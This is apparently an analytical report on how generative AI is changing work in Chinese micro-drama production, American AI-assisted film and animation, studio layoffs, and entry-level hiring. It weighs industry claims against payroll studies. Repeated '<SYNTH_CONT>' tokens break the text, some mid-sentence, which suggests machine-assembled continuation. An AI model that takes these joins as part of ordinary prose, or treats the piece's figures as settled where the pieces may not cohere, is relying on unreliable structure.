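Viewing time limits demand here too. Users of micro-drama apps watched for 95.7 minutes a day in January 2025 and 120.5 minutes by August, before the surge in AI titles. With twenty times as many new titles and the same number of viewers, each person would have to watch for 40 hours a day for each title to get as much viewing time as before. The audience has grown, and Hongguo's daily users more than doubled in the year to July, though some of them may have switched from other apps. With twice as many viewers, each would still have to watch for 20 hours a day.

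Most AI titles therefore go almost unwatched, much like the games that crowd the app stores. In the first quarter, AI titles made up 95% of new releases but only 4% of "core plays", according to a report on the association's figures that Xu cites. The report doesn't define "core plays", so the 4% figure is only a rough guide. In DataEye's data for the Lunar New Year holiday, there were about 50 times as many AI titles as live-action ones, but the live-action titles had 25 times as many plays in total, or about 1,250 times as many per title.

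An executive at the technology company Kunlun Tech counted about 2,450 hits among the 490,000 titles released by September, or 0.5%. The share of AI titles with over 100 million plays was even lower in the winter, falling from 0.18% in December to 0.117% in February (虎嗅网's *AI短剧的下一个风口，是孵化原生AI演员？* (2026)).

DataEye treats 50 million views as the break-even point for a title, and only 1.3% of AI titles reach it. If a title that breaks even there costs 50,000 to 100,000 yuan, its producer earns 1 to 2 yuan per thousand views. Some of the other 98.7% probably avoid a loss, because at those rates a title made for 20,000 yuan could break even with 10 to 20 million views. Some AI producers report profit margins above 50%.

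Competition has nevertheless passed much of the saving on to the platforms. *从横店狂飙到好莱坞，短剧产业正在换一种活法* (旭日东升6831, 2026) reports that AI titles can cost as little as 30,000 to 50,000 yuan to make, but platforms pay only 10,000 to 20,000 for them. These figures come from an account of production for overseas viewers, so they may not apply to the whole market. A contractor selling at these prices loses money on every title unless it also receives a share of later revenue.

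ByteDance can earn money even from a title that nobody watches because, as Xu notes, the producer has already paid for the computing power to run Seedance. ByteDance also sells advertising around the finished dramas on Hongguo and Douyin. Companies that own popular stories have gained too. China Literature, an online fiction company, more than doubled its income from micro-dramas and AI comics to over 430 million yuan.

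### AI or the subsidy cuts?

Seedance 2.0 arrived in the same month that Hongguo's guarantees ended, so we cannot separate their effects from the timing of the job losses. But the size of the subsidy puts a rough limit on how much of the decline the end of the guarantees could explain. At 200,000 to 350,000 yuan per title, 2.5 billion yuan would pay for about 7,000 to 12,500 titles, or 22% to 38% of those released in 2025. If all of them had disappeared and nothing else had changed, live-action filming would have fallen by the same percentage, well short of the 70% to 80% that people in the industry describe.

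The limit is not exact. A company that lost its guaranteed orders might have closed and stopped making unsubsidised titles too. But AI may also have encouraged Hongguo to end the guarantees, since the platform could fill its catalogue far more cheaply. A director told 刘 that people in Hengdian had become afraid to start new projects even earlier, when they began hearing about AI dramas at the end of 2025.

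Producers' later decisions also suggest that AI mattered more than the subsidy cut. Ma spoke to a production manager whose new employer kept postponing his start date, then cancelled the job because it had switched entirely to AI. If the cut had been the only problem, companies like this one would have made fewer dramas or closed, rather than using AI to carry on without a crew.

Investment was falling in the rest of the industry too. 沈 and colleagues report that the average number of crews filming in Hengdian each week fell by 25% in the first half of 2026, to fewer than 23. That is too few to include all the micro-drama crews, so the figure probably covers mainly films and longer series. In an interview for *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions* (Jiang, 2026), the actor Yin Jiaxuan blames this wider decline and changes in platform policy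 as well as AI.

### The regulator backs live action

Chinese regulators have begun to favour dramas with human actors. Since 1 September, producers have had to label every episode of an AI micro-drama. By mid-September, platforms had removed 68,000 titles for breaking content rules, and more than 90% of the removed material came from AI dramas (陈, 2026, *前8个月上线微短剧43万部 AI剧占比超九成*). Platforms have also opened dedicated sections for live-action titles.

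On 5 November an official from the broadcasting regulator promised to support live-action dramas through funding, recommendation algorithms and awards. The official said the aim was to keep the number of AI dramas steady and improve their quality. Platforms must have a person review every title before release. At 1,800 titles a day and 100 minutes each, watching all 3,000 hours of video would take about 375 reviewers working eight hours a day.

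To bring crews back, Hengdian stopped charging rent for more than 130 studios in October. It expects this and other discounts to cut the cost of filming there by about 30%. Live action would still cost several times as much as AI, so a lasting recovery probably depends on platforms paying more for live-action titles. Even a small recovery could have a large effect on employment. On the middle assumptions above, 1,000 more live-action micro-dramas would provide as much work as 74,000 made with AI.

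## AI-assisted film and animation in the United States

Most Chinese AI micro-dramas need no film crew, but the best-known American productions to use generative AI still put actors and a crew on a set, and use AI to create much of what surrounds the actors. Jon Erwin, who built his career on faith-based films, has described his methods in unusual detail and argues that they will bring jobs back to Hollywood. He has a commercial interest in that argument because he runs Innovative Dreams, a company that rents AI-equipped studios to other producers.

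### From *House of David* to *Moses*

Erwin's series *House of David*, about the biblical king, began on Amazon's Prime Video in 2025. In the first season, 73 of the 850 effects shots used AI, according to Allard School of Law's *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*. The crew filmed actors against green screens for a sequence about the origins of the giant Goliath, and AI generated the dark sky, rain, mountains and winged angels around them. The makers told Runway, which supplied one of the AI tools, that a scene had taken a couple of weeks instead of four or five months.

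The second season of *House of David* had between 350 and 400 AI images, according to TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2*. AI filled the battlefields with thousands of soldiers. The crew, which had previously filmed only on location in Greece, shot some scenes in Los Angeles in front of a wall of LED screens.

*The Old Stories: Moses*, a three-episode prequel starring Ben Kingsley, relied on AI much more heavily. Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs* reports that Erwin wrote the script in January 2026 and made a four-minute trailer entirely with AI, and that Amazon ordered the series the same month. A crew of 100 then filmed all three episodes in Los Angeles in one week. TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up* reports that they had prepared for three weeks for a project that Erwin said would once have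 needed six months.

Screens around the set displayed the scenery while the actors performed. Disney's *The Mandalorian* had used this technique since 2019, but its artists spent months building each digital world before filming began. On *Moses*, artists could make new scenery in three or four days and change it during the shoot. AI produced the waves for the parting of the Red Sea in less than an hour, and Kingsley reacted to a tidal wave on the screens. For a palace in Egypt, the crew stacked cardboard boxes as columns and used AI to cover them with carvings. The set had room for only 20 extras, so the crew used AI to add hundreds more. AI also made Kingsley look younger, but Erwin did not alter the performance and calls replacing an actor his "line in the sand".

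Erwin's film *Young Washington*, released in July 2026, used AI more sparingly. He described the work in a Variety interview carried by Hiru News.

| Production | Shots using AI | Reported workforce | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *House of David*, season 1 | 73 | 600 people | Less than one episode of some larger series |
| *House of David*, season 2 | 350 to 400 | | Under $5 million per episode |
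| *Moses* | | Crew of 100, or 600 people in all | Undisclosed |
| *Young Washington* | About 100 | Included five AI artists and an AI producer | |

Audiences have not rejected these productions outright, and *House of David* reached 44 million viewers. Critics were less enthusiastic about the later work, as the title of Religion Unplugged's *‘The Old Stories: Moses’ Offers Up A Biblical Epic With An Artificial Soul* suggests. *Young Washington* scored 61% on Rotten Tomatoes, and some viewers attacked its use of AI, as D'Silva reported in *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director* (2026). Erwin replied that some of those viewers were complaining about traditional effects.

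### How much money AI saves

Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes of the second season of *House of David*, said each episode cost less than $5 million. Studios had thought the show would need $12 million to $15 million an episode, so the saving was at least 58% to 67%. Erwin would not disclose the budgets.

Other AI production companies claim smaller savings, according to eWeek's *AI Film Studios Are Challenging Hollywood’s Traditional Production Model* (2026). Studio executives and producers interviewed for McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* report the smallest gains.

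| Who made the estimate | Estimated gain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Jon Erwin | More than 70% lower cost, three to five times faster | His way of combining AI with live action |
| George Strompolos, head of the AI studio Promise | 20% to 50% lower cost | Films combining actors and AI |
| D Ryan Reeb, of the AI studio Obsidian | 30% to 40% lower cost | Film production |
| Executives interviewed by McKinsey | 5% to 10% higher productivity | Particular tasks |

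The first three estimates come from people promoting AI production. Erwin's and Thomas's figures also depend on what a series would have cost without AI, and there is no version of *House of David* made without AI to compare. A director with $5 million an episode and no AI would probably have filmed fewer soldiers rather than spend $15 million. The first season was also cheap, although AI contributed to fewer than one in ten of its effects shots. Those may have been the most expensive shots, but other savings must explain some of the low cost.

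McKinsey's figures are low partly because they describe early trials at established companies. Most of those trials involved planning a film, but filming makes up most of the work and has changed less, so a 10% gain in drawing storyboards barely affects the cost of a whole film. Executives also said much AI footage was not yet good enough for premium productions.

### Would cheaper series employ more people?

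Erwin responds to worries about AI taking jobs in Los Angeles by asking, "What jobs?" He blames Hollywood's job losses on productions that have become too slow and expensive for studios to approve. If productions were quicker and cheaper, he argues, studios would approve more of them and "you can employ more people in aggregate".

The filmmaker Justine Bateman draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortage of work. She told Wired that Hollywood has more workers than jobs, so a labour-saving tool solves a problem only for executives who want wider profit margins. Her argument would hold if studios ordered a fixed number of series, but Erwin's case depends on their ordering many more when the cost falls.

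Spending on labour could fall even if cheaper production leads to more episodes. Suppose a streaming service has $60 million for historical drama. It can order five episodes at $12 million each or twelve at $5 million. If 70% of the budget goes to labour, the service spends $42 million on labour either way. But if AI software and computing reduce labour's share to 60% for the twelve cheaper episodes, it spends $36 million, or 14% less.

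Total employment can rise only if the service spends more overall, hires people at lower pay, or brings back work from abroad. It might spend more if cheap series were profitable where expensive ones would have lost money, as Erwin expects.

Erwin says it is wrong to compare *Moses* with a more expensive version that would have employed more extras, because without AI "Moses would have never been made". The origins of *House of David* partly support him, since executives told him "to just come up with a smaller idea" when he first pitched it. But a smaller series would also have employed people. The relevant comparison is with whatever Amazon would otherwise have ordered with the same money, which might have been a modest drama with a longer shoot.

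The amount of work on *Moses* is also uncertain. In February, Erwin said that *House of David* had employed 600 people, according to Chattaway's *Newsbites*. TheWrap later reported that Erwin said *Moses* employed 600 in Los Angeles. The figure of 600 may include actors, editors, effects artists and suppliers, or someone may have confused the two productions. Neither this figure nor the crew count of 100 shows how long people worked. If 600 people worked for one week each, they provided about 12 full-time equivalents. A conventional shoot that employed the same 100-person crew for ten weeks would provide as much work on set as ten productions like *Moses*.

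Some of the lost work would have been outside the United States. Studios often send rotoscoping to India, and filming *House of David* partly in Los Angeles moved work there from Greece. A production can therefore employ fewer people in total and still employ more Americans. But AI does not always bring filming to the United States. For *Young Washington*, Erwin filmed actors in a 50-foot pool and used AI to turn it into an icy river. He said the advantage was that "we didn't have to leave Ireland".

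The effect on extras depends on what a director would otherwise have done. Hiring 300 extras for three days on *Moses* would have provided 900 days of work, while hiring 20 would have provided 60. But film-makers were duplicating small crowds to make them look larger long before generative AI. Erwin did this with older effects software on *Young Washington*, after hiring enough extras for the closer shots.

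Payroll records would give a much better test than Erwin's headcounts. Researchers would need the hours worked by effects artists, extras and set crews in each country, for several AI-assisted series and conventional ones of similar length. Credits could show whether five AI artists had replaced a larger effects team, but they do not record working time, and productions rarely credit extras. To test the claim about additional productions, researchers would also need studios' budgets and lists of projects rejected as too expensive. If total hours rose at studios that adopted AI but not at similar studios that did not, Erwin's argument would have strong support.

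### Animated films with crews of about 30

AI could reduce labour more in animation than in live action, because animation has no live shoot to preserve. The most closely watched example is *Critterz*, a film intended to show what OpenAI's tools can do. The Decoder's *OpenAI backs Critterz to show generative AI can deliver* reports that about 30 people planned to make it for under $30 million in nine months, instead of the usual three years. Artists draw the characters, AI turns the drawings into finished images, and actors provide the voices.

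If 30 people made *Critterz* in nine months as planned, it would take about 1,170 person-weeks of work, or 7% of the 16,500 to which Pixar has reportedly limited its future films. The $30 million budget makes this figure doubtful, however, because it comes to more than $1.3 million per person per year. A large part of the budget must go to the voice cast, computing, other expenses or workers not included in the 30. The budget is lower than the roughly $200 million for a Pixar film and the estimated $100 million for Netflix's *KPop Demon Hunters*, but some conventional animated films have cost less than $30 million, according to Creative Bloq's *Will OpenAI's Critterz make or break AI filmmaking?*

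*Critterz* missed its planned premiere at the Cannes Film Festival in May 2026 after OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, and the producers had to look for another AI supplier (Bloomberg Law's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026)). They now plan to release it in early 2027. Even if the delay doubled the work, the film would take only about 14% as much labour as a Pixar film.

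*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a dystopian film from Fable Studios, opened in a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December 2026. About 31 people made it, and AI generated every image, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). The Academy ruled it ineligible for the Oscar for best animated feature. Its producer, Edward Saatchi, is still offering it to cinemas as animation. It is too early to know how many people will pay to see it.

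Other fully AI-made productions have struggled. A Chinese AI feature from Bona Film Group flopped in October (Lang, *China's First AI Feature Flops At The Chinese Box Office*, 2026). An AI-generated season of the Indian epic *Mahabharat* appealed to viewers less than its makers had hoped. Stephan Bugaj, an executive at the company behind it, told TheWrap that Indian audiences care whether a show is good, not whether AI made it. If he is right, better tools could solve the problem.

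Animators can also use AI without reducing labour. For the short film *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a team led by former Pixar storyboard artist Connie He did the animation themselves, then used Google DeepMind's models to add a painterly finish based on their own style. Connie He thinks this probably cost more than ordinary animation would have. The film is an example of reinvestment in quality, but few studios have Google's reason to pay for research.

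Film-makers who adopt AI also risk a backlash. The animator Jorge R. Gutierrez joined an Amazon fund for AI projects in May 2026 and left two days later after fierce criticism online. Such criticism may slow the fall in labour per title, but it discourages the extra productions that Erwin hopes for.

### Two forecasts for 2026

In November 2023 Jeffrey Katzenberg, a co-founder of DreamWorks, said that a world-class animated film had once taken 500 artists five years, and predicted that within three years, with AI, it would take less than a tenth of that.

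The three years in Katzenberg's forecast are now over. His starting figure of 500 artists for five years equals 2,500 person-years if every artist worked the whole time. Pixar's recent films took 18,500 to just over 20,000 person-weeks, or roughly 400 person-years, so his figure was either far too high or described crews that were rarely at full strength. Pixar's new limit, which an employee described in Lang's *Pixar Hit By Disney Layoffs Amid ‘Long And Lean’ Production Shift* (2026), cuts labour per film by only about 11% to 18%, and it is unclear whether AI made that reduction possible. The plan for *Critterz* fits Katzenberg's forecast, but nobody has yet shown that a crew of that size can make a film to Pixar's standard.

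The other forecast, CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024), estimated that generative AI would disrupt 21.4% of American film, television and animation jobs by 2026, or about 118,500 out of 555,000. CVL surveyed 300 executives and managers in six entertainment industries, from film to publishing, in late 2023. Almost two-thirds expected AI to help consolidate or replace job titles in their division within three years. CVL combined their expectations with earlier research on which jobs contained tasks that AI could do. That research did not assume that AI would replace workers rather than help them, so the forecast is more cautious than its usual headline implies.

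CVL counted a job as disrupted if AI was likely to affect enough of its tasks for an employer to consolidate, replace or eliminate it. If a studio combines the work of two sound editors into one job, AI has disrupted two jobs but the studio has lost only one. If a 3D modeller starts supervising AI models under a new job title, AI has disrupted one job and eliminated none. Confusingly, CVL sometimes called the same jobs "displaced".

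The survey was also a weak basis for such a precise number. If the 300 managers were spread evenly over the six industries, only 50 worked in film, television and animation. About a third of managers in that industry expected AI to displace sound editors and 3D modellers, and a sample of 50 would give that share a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The answers about AI's current effects were also puzzling, because only 25% of businesses had an AI programme and another 47% were planning one or had just begun, yet 75% of respondents said AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division. Some respondents may have used AI without a formal programme, or counted small changes in duties.

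As a forecast of job losses, 118,500 was much too high. Even if AI had caused all 47,600 of the production job losses between February 2024 and February 2026, that would be 40% of CVL's figure. The comparison is imperfect because CVL's 555,000 jobs cover more of the industry, but the evidence on the streaming bust suggests that AI caused only a small part of the decline.

Payroll data cannot show whether AI affected 118,500 jobs in the broader sense. That would require a survey comparing what workers do now with what they did in 2023. The figure is plausible if small changes count, since many studios now use AI for planning, dubbing and sorting footage. The figure excludes freelancers, whom CVL considered especially vulnerable.

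### Debt, mergers and the layoffs of 2026

Studio executives are counting on AI to lower costs, but few have said how much of the money will go into new films. Skydance has $87 billion of debt after buying Warner Bros. Discovery, and it plans to save at least $6 billion a year within three years. Lang's *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden* (2026) breaks down the target:

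| Area | Planned annual saving | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate operations | $2.2 billion | Combining departments, closing offices, AI for administration |
| Technology | $1.4 billion | Merging computer systems, AI for programming |
| Contractors and suppliers | $1.4 billion | Fewer suppliers, cheaper contracts |
| Marketing | $1 billion | Combined campaigns, less promotion |

Skydance has not said how much of this depends on AI. Its chief executive, David Ellison, indicated that the forecasts do not yet include possible AI savings in film production. He argues that lower costs could encourage studios to take more risks on original films. This is reasonable because a studio can afford more failures when each one costs less. But the company may need the savings to pay its debt. At 7% interest, $87 billion of debt would cost about $6.1 billion a year, slightly more than the whole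 savings target. Skydance told shareholders that its priorities were growth and paying down debt.

Skydance may cut up to 8,000 jobs, about half of Warner's workforce in the United States and Canada, according to an unnamed source in Lang's *Skydance Could Cut Half Of Warner Bros. Jobs* (2026). Skydance has not confirmed the number. The merger and the debt would be reason enough for large cuts without AI, but AI may allow the company to cut deeper in administration and programming.

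Disney has no comparable debt crisis. It cut about 1,000 jobs in April, hundreds more in July and others in September, and in November it was reportedly planning to eliminate thousands. Lang's *Disney’s Year Of Cuts Continues, Thousands More Layoffs Incoming* (2026) reports that operating income from its businesses had risen 21% in a recent quarter. Its chief executive, Josh D'Amaro, reportedly intends to put part of the savings into films and television, along with technology, theme parks and cruise ships. The company is also returning billions to shareholders. D'Amaro has said he wants a "technologically-enabled workforce", which suggests some role for AI, but the first cuts of the year followed a merger of marketing departments.

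Pixar cut about 150 employees in July, in a year when *Hoppers* and *Toy Story 5* had together taken more than $1.1 billion. The new limit on labour per film can explain the cuts, but weak demand cannot, given what those films earned. If earlier films took 20,000 person-weeks each, Pixar would have to make about six films for every five it used to make to employ the same number of people. Studios spent savings on more elaborate images for decades, but Pixar, one of the leaders in computer animation, is now trying to use less labour on each film.

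Netflix laid off about 1,000 people in October, or 6% of its staff, although its profits had grown by 26% in 2025. Most of them worked in product development, technology, legal affairs and human resources, according to Lang's *Netflix Layoffs Hit Animation As Streamer Cuts 1,000 Jobs* (2026). At least two animation executives also lost their jobs, but it is unclear whether any artists did. Investors were worried about slowing viewer engagement and competition from YouTube. Netflix has also agreed to pay up to $600 million for an AI company founded by the actor Ben Affleck, but the layoffs are poor evidence that AI is replacing film crews, because most of the people laid off did not work in film production.

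Amazon, Erwin's main backer, has linked layoffs to AI more openly, naming it among the reasons for cutting about 30,000 corporate jobs, some of them at Prime Video. But these were office jobs, and the announcement does not show how many of them AI replaced.

### Are studios ordering more titles?

Available counts do not show the increase that Erwin predicts. There were fewer American streaming series in 2025 than in 2022, and the number of films covered by the writers' union barely changed between 2022 and 2024. These figures are too early to rule out a later rise, because studios usually order a series a year or more before releasing it, and AI could produce little usable footage before 2025. A trend started by *Moses* would appear only in counts for 2026 and later.

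McKinsey projects that American spending on original films and series will fall by 2% a year, or about 10% over five years, as companies buy more sports rights and older programmes. If AI cut the cost of a title by 30% over that period, studios could order 29% more titles with the smaller budget. Spending on labour would still fall by 10%, or by more if a larger share of the budget went to AI. The projection excludes any effect of AI, which could make original programmes more attractive to buyers.

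Erwin compares AI to digital cameras, which gave him a way into film-making when he could not get work on productions that used film. McKinsey cites digital cameras as an example of a saving that mostly went to distributors as higher profits. Many producers compete to sell programmes, while seven buyers account for 84% of American spending on them. Buyers also know roughly what each production costs, so they can demand a lower price when costs fall. They might ask for something like the film planned in a project Longreads describes, which would cost perhaps $10 million but look closer to a $100 million one.

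Small teams could avoid these buyers by publishing on YouTube and similar sites, but their audience would bring in less money. McKinsey estimates that if such sites gained another 5% of American film and television viewing, traditional distributors, which now pay for most professional productions, would lose $13.2 billion in revenue and the sites would gain only $7.5 billion. The sites would also keep a share of that $7.5 billion.

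## What happens to entry-level work

If AI does lead American studios to make many more titles, total employment could rise while beginners lose work. That will happen if AI takes over a larger share of the tasks studios give beginners than of those they give experienced workers.

### When total work rises and junior work falls

Suppose an industry makes 100 films a year, each taking 100,000 paid hours, and entry-level workers do 40% of those hours. AI then cuts the labour per film to 40,000 hours and the number of films triples to 300, but the entry-level share of the hours drops to 15%.

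| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 100 | 300 | +200% |
| Paid hours per film | 100,000 | 40,000 | −60% |
| Total paid hours | 10 million | 12 million | +20% |
| Juniors' hours | 4 million | 1.8 million | −55% |
| Experienced workers' hours | 6 million | 10.2 million | +70% |

This is more than a full offset, and official employment figures would show a growing industry. But each film now provides 6,000 hours of junior work instead of 40,000, so the industry would have to make about 670 films to give beginners as much work as before. If it made only 300, each film would need to keep a third of its original junior hours to provide the same total.

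The junior share of jobs does not always fall. Among American television writers it hardly changed after 2022, and juniors lost jobs mainly because companies made fewer series. In film and animation, the share depends on how much of a typical first job AI can do.

### The usual first jobs

Newcomers have traditionally started with in-betweening and clean-up, rotoscoping, revising storyboards, assisting an editor, or running errands as a production assistant. Long before generative AI, American studios had computerised much of the drawing or sent it abroad, and they had sent rotoscoping abroad too. Many of the beginners whose work AI now threatens are therefore in India and other countries.

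AI can do part of all five jobs, but much of the evidence on how well comes from companies with an interest in the answer. According to Cartoon Brew's summary, a 2025 animation report by Audrey Schomer of the research firm Luminate lists colouring, in-betweening and previsualisation (making rough versions of scenes for planning) among the tasks that AI may automate. Animaj, the studio behind the children's series *Pocoyo*, claims that its AI models can cut production time by 85%, with animators refining the results. *Pocoyo* has simple characters on a mostly blank white background, so other series would probably save less time.

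Independent users are more cautious. In *Generative AI in the creative sector*, Carter, Foster and colleagues describe interviews with ten creative workers in New Zealand, held in late 2025 for a Massey University pilot study. The interviewees used AI mostly for administration and, after that, for trying out ideas, including storyboards and script breakdowns. They were wary of using it in finished work unless a person checked everything, and some spent more time fixing its mistakes than they saved by using it. Video models have improved a lot since those interviews.

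| First job | What AI tools can do | What usually still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| In-betweening and clean-up | Generate and colour the frames between key poses | Correcting odd movements and inconsistent drawings |
| Rotoscoping | Trace most people and objects through a shot | Fixing difficult edges, such as hair or blurred movement |
| Storyboard revision | Draw many versions of a scene quickly | Choosing shots that tell the story |
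| Assistant editing | Transcribe interviews and sort footage | Checking the results and solving technical problems |
| Production assistance | Draft schedules and summarise meetings | Moving equipment, running errands and controlling access to the set |

Production assistants on set seem the safest of these workers. *The Art in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Future Skills Centre's report on Canada's creative workers, places physical work among the tasks that current tools affect least. But AI can still leave assistants with fewer days of work by shortening the shoot. Jon Erwin's crew filmed all three episodes of *Moses* in a week, so an assistant on that set had a week's work there.

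### Young workers in payroll records

The largest studies of young workers cover the whole American economy, so they offer only indirect evidence about film. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

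Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment across all ages still grew by about 4% in the most exposed group.

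Earlier versions of the study put the relative fall at 13% and then 16%, after adjusting for anything that affected a whole firm. The 19% figure is unadjusted. The unadjusted gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in under a year.

The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where, judging by a sample of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Where people mostly used AI to help with their own work, young workers' employment held steady or rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern using a measure of exposure to image generators, which is more relevant to illustrators and animators.

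These records leave out much of the film industry. ADP's figures cover employees, mostly at larger firms, but most American special effects artists and animators are self-employed. If studios give fewer short contracts to beginners, payroll data will not show it.

### Firms that adopted AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms instead of occupations. It uses LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from about 281,000 American firms, and counts a firm as an AI adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

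From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters as at other firms. At adopters, it then fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, according to the May 2026 version of the study, while senior employment kept growing. Slower hiring again explains most of the fall. Adopters also began to drop tasks that AI could do from their junior job ads, but not from their senior ones.

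The fall in entry-level hiring began in early 2023, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If managers overestimated AI, hiring could recover, although AI has improved so quickly since then that many of their expectations may have come true. Either way, a film studio could stop recruiting beginners well before AI can do their jobs.

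The 9% is not a national figure, because adopters account for about 16% of the jobs in the data and some of the people they did not hire will have found work at other firms.

### How much is a general hiring slowdown?

When companies stop hiring for any reason, beginners are affected first. Suppose a firm has 90 experienced workers and ten juniors, and each year it promotes five juniors and hires five replacements. If it stops hiring for a year but still promotes five juniors, it ends up with 95 experienced workers and five juniors. The number of juniors has halved, even though nobody lost a job and AI played no part.

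Iscenko and Curto Millet argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that this kind of slowdown explains the pattern in the payroll data. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They blame the sharp rise in American interest rates that began in March 2022 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then fell about as much for senior roles as for junior ones.

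Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in a February 2026 note and added further tests in August. In the August version, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed that figure. The gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that AI adopters had not cut junior jobs more than other firms after earlier rate rises.

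These replies are not conclusive. The measure of interest-rate sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12% in the industries most exposed to AI. According to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), the Census paper attributes up to a quarter of that fall to interest rates.

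Young workers' employment fell by similar amounts before generative AI existed, which is another reason for caution about attributing the recent fall to AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found that around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, young workers' employment in the same industries fell by about 15% to 18% relative to older workers and other industries. The recent fall, measured the same way, is about 16%. However, older workers in these industries also lost jobs in the earlier recessions, whereas their employment has held up since 2022.

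Two other findings weaken the case that AI is reducing entry-level work. Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, and adjusting for that halves the 18-point fall in the August study. This could mean that the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, or that AI is good at what colleges teach. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 2 points in a national census survey, compared with 13 in ADP's data.

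A hiring slowdown clearly explains part of the decline. It does not easily explain why the gap kept growing for more than three years or why the gap is largest where AI does whole tasks. AI has probably reduced junior hiring, but the studies cannot establish by how much.

### Fewer openings and more experienced applicants

Recent data point to a worse job market for beginners. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that senior postings rose while entry-level postings fell. In May 2026, people with at least three years' experience sent 76% of the applications for entry-level jobs, and people with at least ten years' experience sent 30%. Unemployment among new American graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR.

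Employers have also changed the content of the jobs they advertise. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used AI models to list the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025 and estimate which ones AI could speed up. The share of such tasks fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, about half of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI, and about 40% from changes in the tasks of similar jobs. For senior roles, employers mainly advertised fewer of the most exposed jobs, while for junior roles they also changed the tasks.

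None of these figures is specific to film or animation. For beginners in those fields, a change in tasks could matter as much as fewer job openings. A studio might still hire junior animators but have them check AI-generated movement, which would give them much less practice at animating.

### What creative workers report and expect

Surveys of creative workers are more directly relevant to film, although they rely on self-reports. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 illustrators, designers, animators and other artists between October 2025 and January 2026.

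| Effect of generative AI | Share of artists reporting it |
|---|---|
| Fewer opportunities to earn income | 90% |
| Less job security or a less stable clientele | 75% |
| Disruption to their employment or business | 61% |
| Lower income | 54% |
| Shorter deadlines | 33% |

Many more artists reported fewer opportunities than reported lower income, so for some of them, prospects may have worsened without affecting earnings yet. The sample is also far from typical, because people with a grievance were more likely to answer. Jiang, who is both an illustrator and a researcher, recruited most of the artists through social media, and 99% of them disliked generative AI. The published results do not separate beginners from established artists, although one illustrator described younger artists giving up because they saw no future in art.

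Queen Mary University of London's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI* describes similar complaints in Britain, where freelancers felt less secure than employees. Some workers said employers now often asked them to review AI-generated work instead of making their own. The study drew on workshops and surveys with 335 people in 2024, according to the Institute for the Future of Work, one of the organisations behind it. The researchers recruited through four unions, so this sample may be unrepresentative too.

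The Massey interviewees worried about job losses, but none could name a paid role their own organisation had cut because of AI. Some thought larger organisations were hiring photographers and videographers less often for quick jobs. Many pointed to tight budgets and other problems older than generative AI, and several thought the financial climate since the pandemic had done more harm than AI. According to Massey University's *Pilot study shows generative AI use in creative industries impacts entry level* (2026), they still expected AI to replace what one called "the work people do to get a foot in the door". Much of that work was badly paid or unpaid. Losing unpaid work does not reduce employment, but it gives beginners one fewer way to meet people who might hire them later.

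The most quoted figures about animation are forecasts. In a 2024 survey cited in Luminate's report, 55% of entertainment workers expected AI to have a major impact on animators within two years. The Animation Guild's *Critical Crossroads*, published in September 2024, warned that studios would be most likely to merge or eliminate entry-level positions. *Gen AI & the prospect for Animation Jobs*, a blog article about the guild's report, gives some of the numbers behind the warning: 78% of companies involved in animation expected to adopt generative AI early, 51% planned to use it for 3D models and other assets, and 41% for 2D artwork.

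These figures appear to come from the survey behind CVL Economics' forecast of disrupted jobs. They show what companies planned in late 2023, not how many beginners they have since stopped hiring. The guild also had a reason to stress the danger because it was negotiating a new contract that year.

### Who will train experienced artists?

A film studio that uses AI still needs people who can tell whether a movement looks natural or a cut works. Most people learn this by doing simpler work while someone experienced corrects it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend on this kind of practical knowledge.

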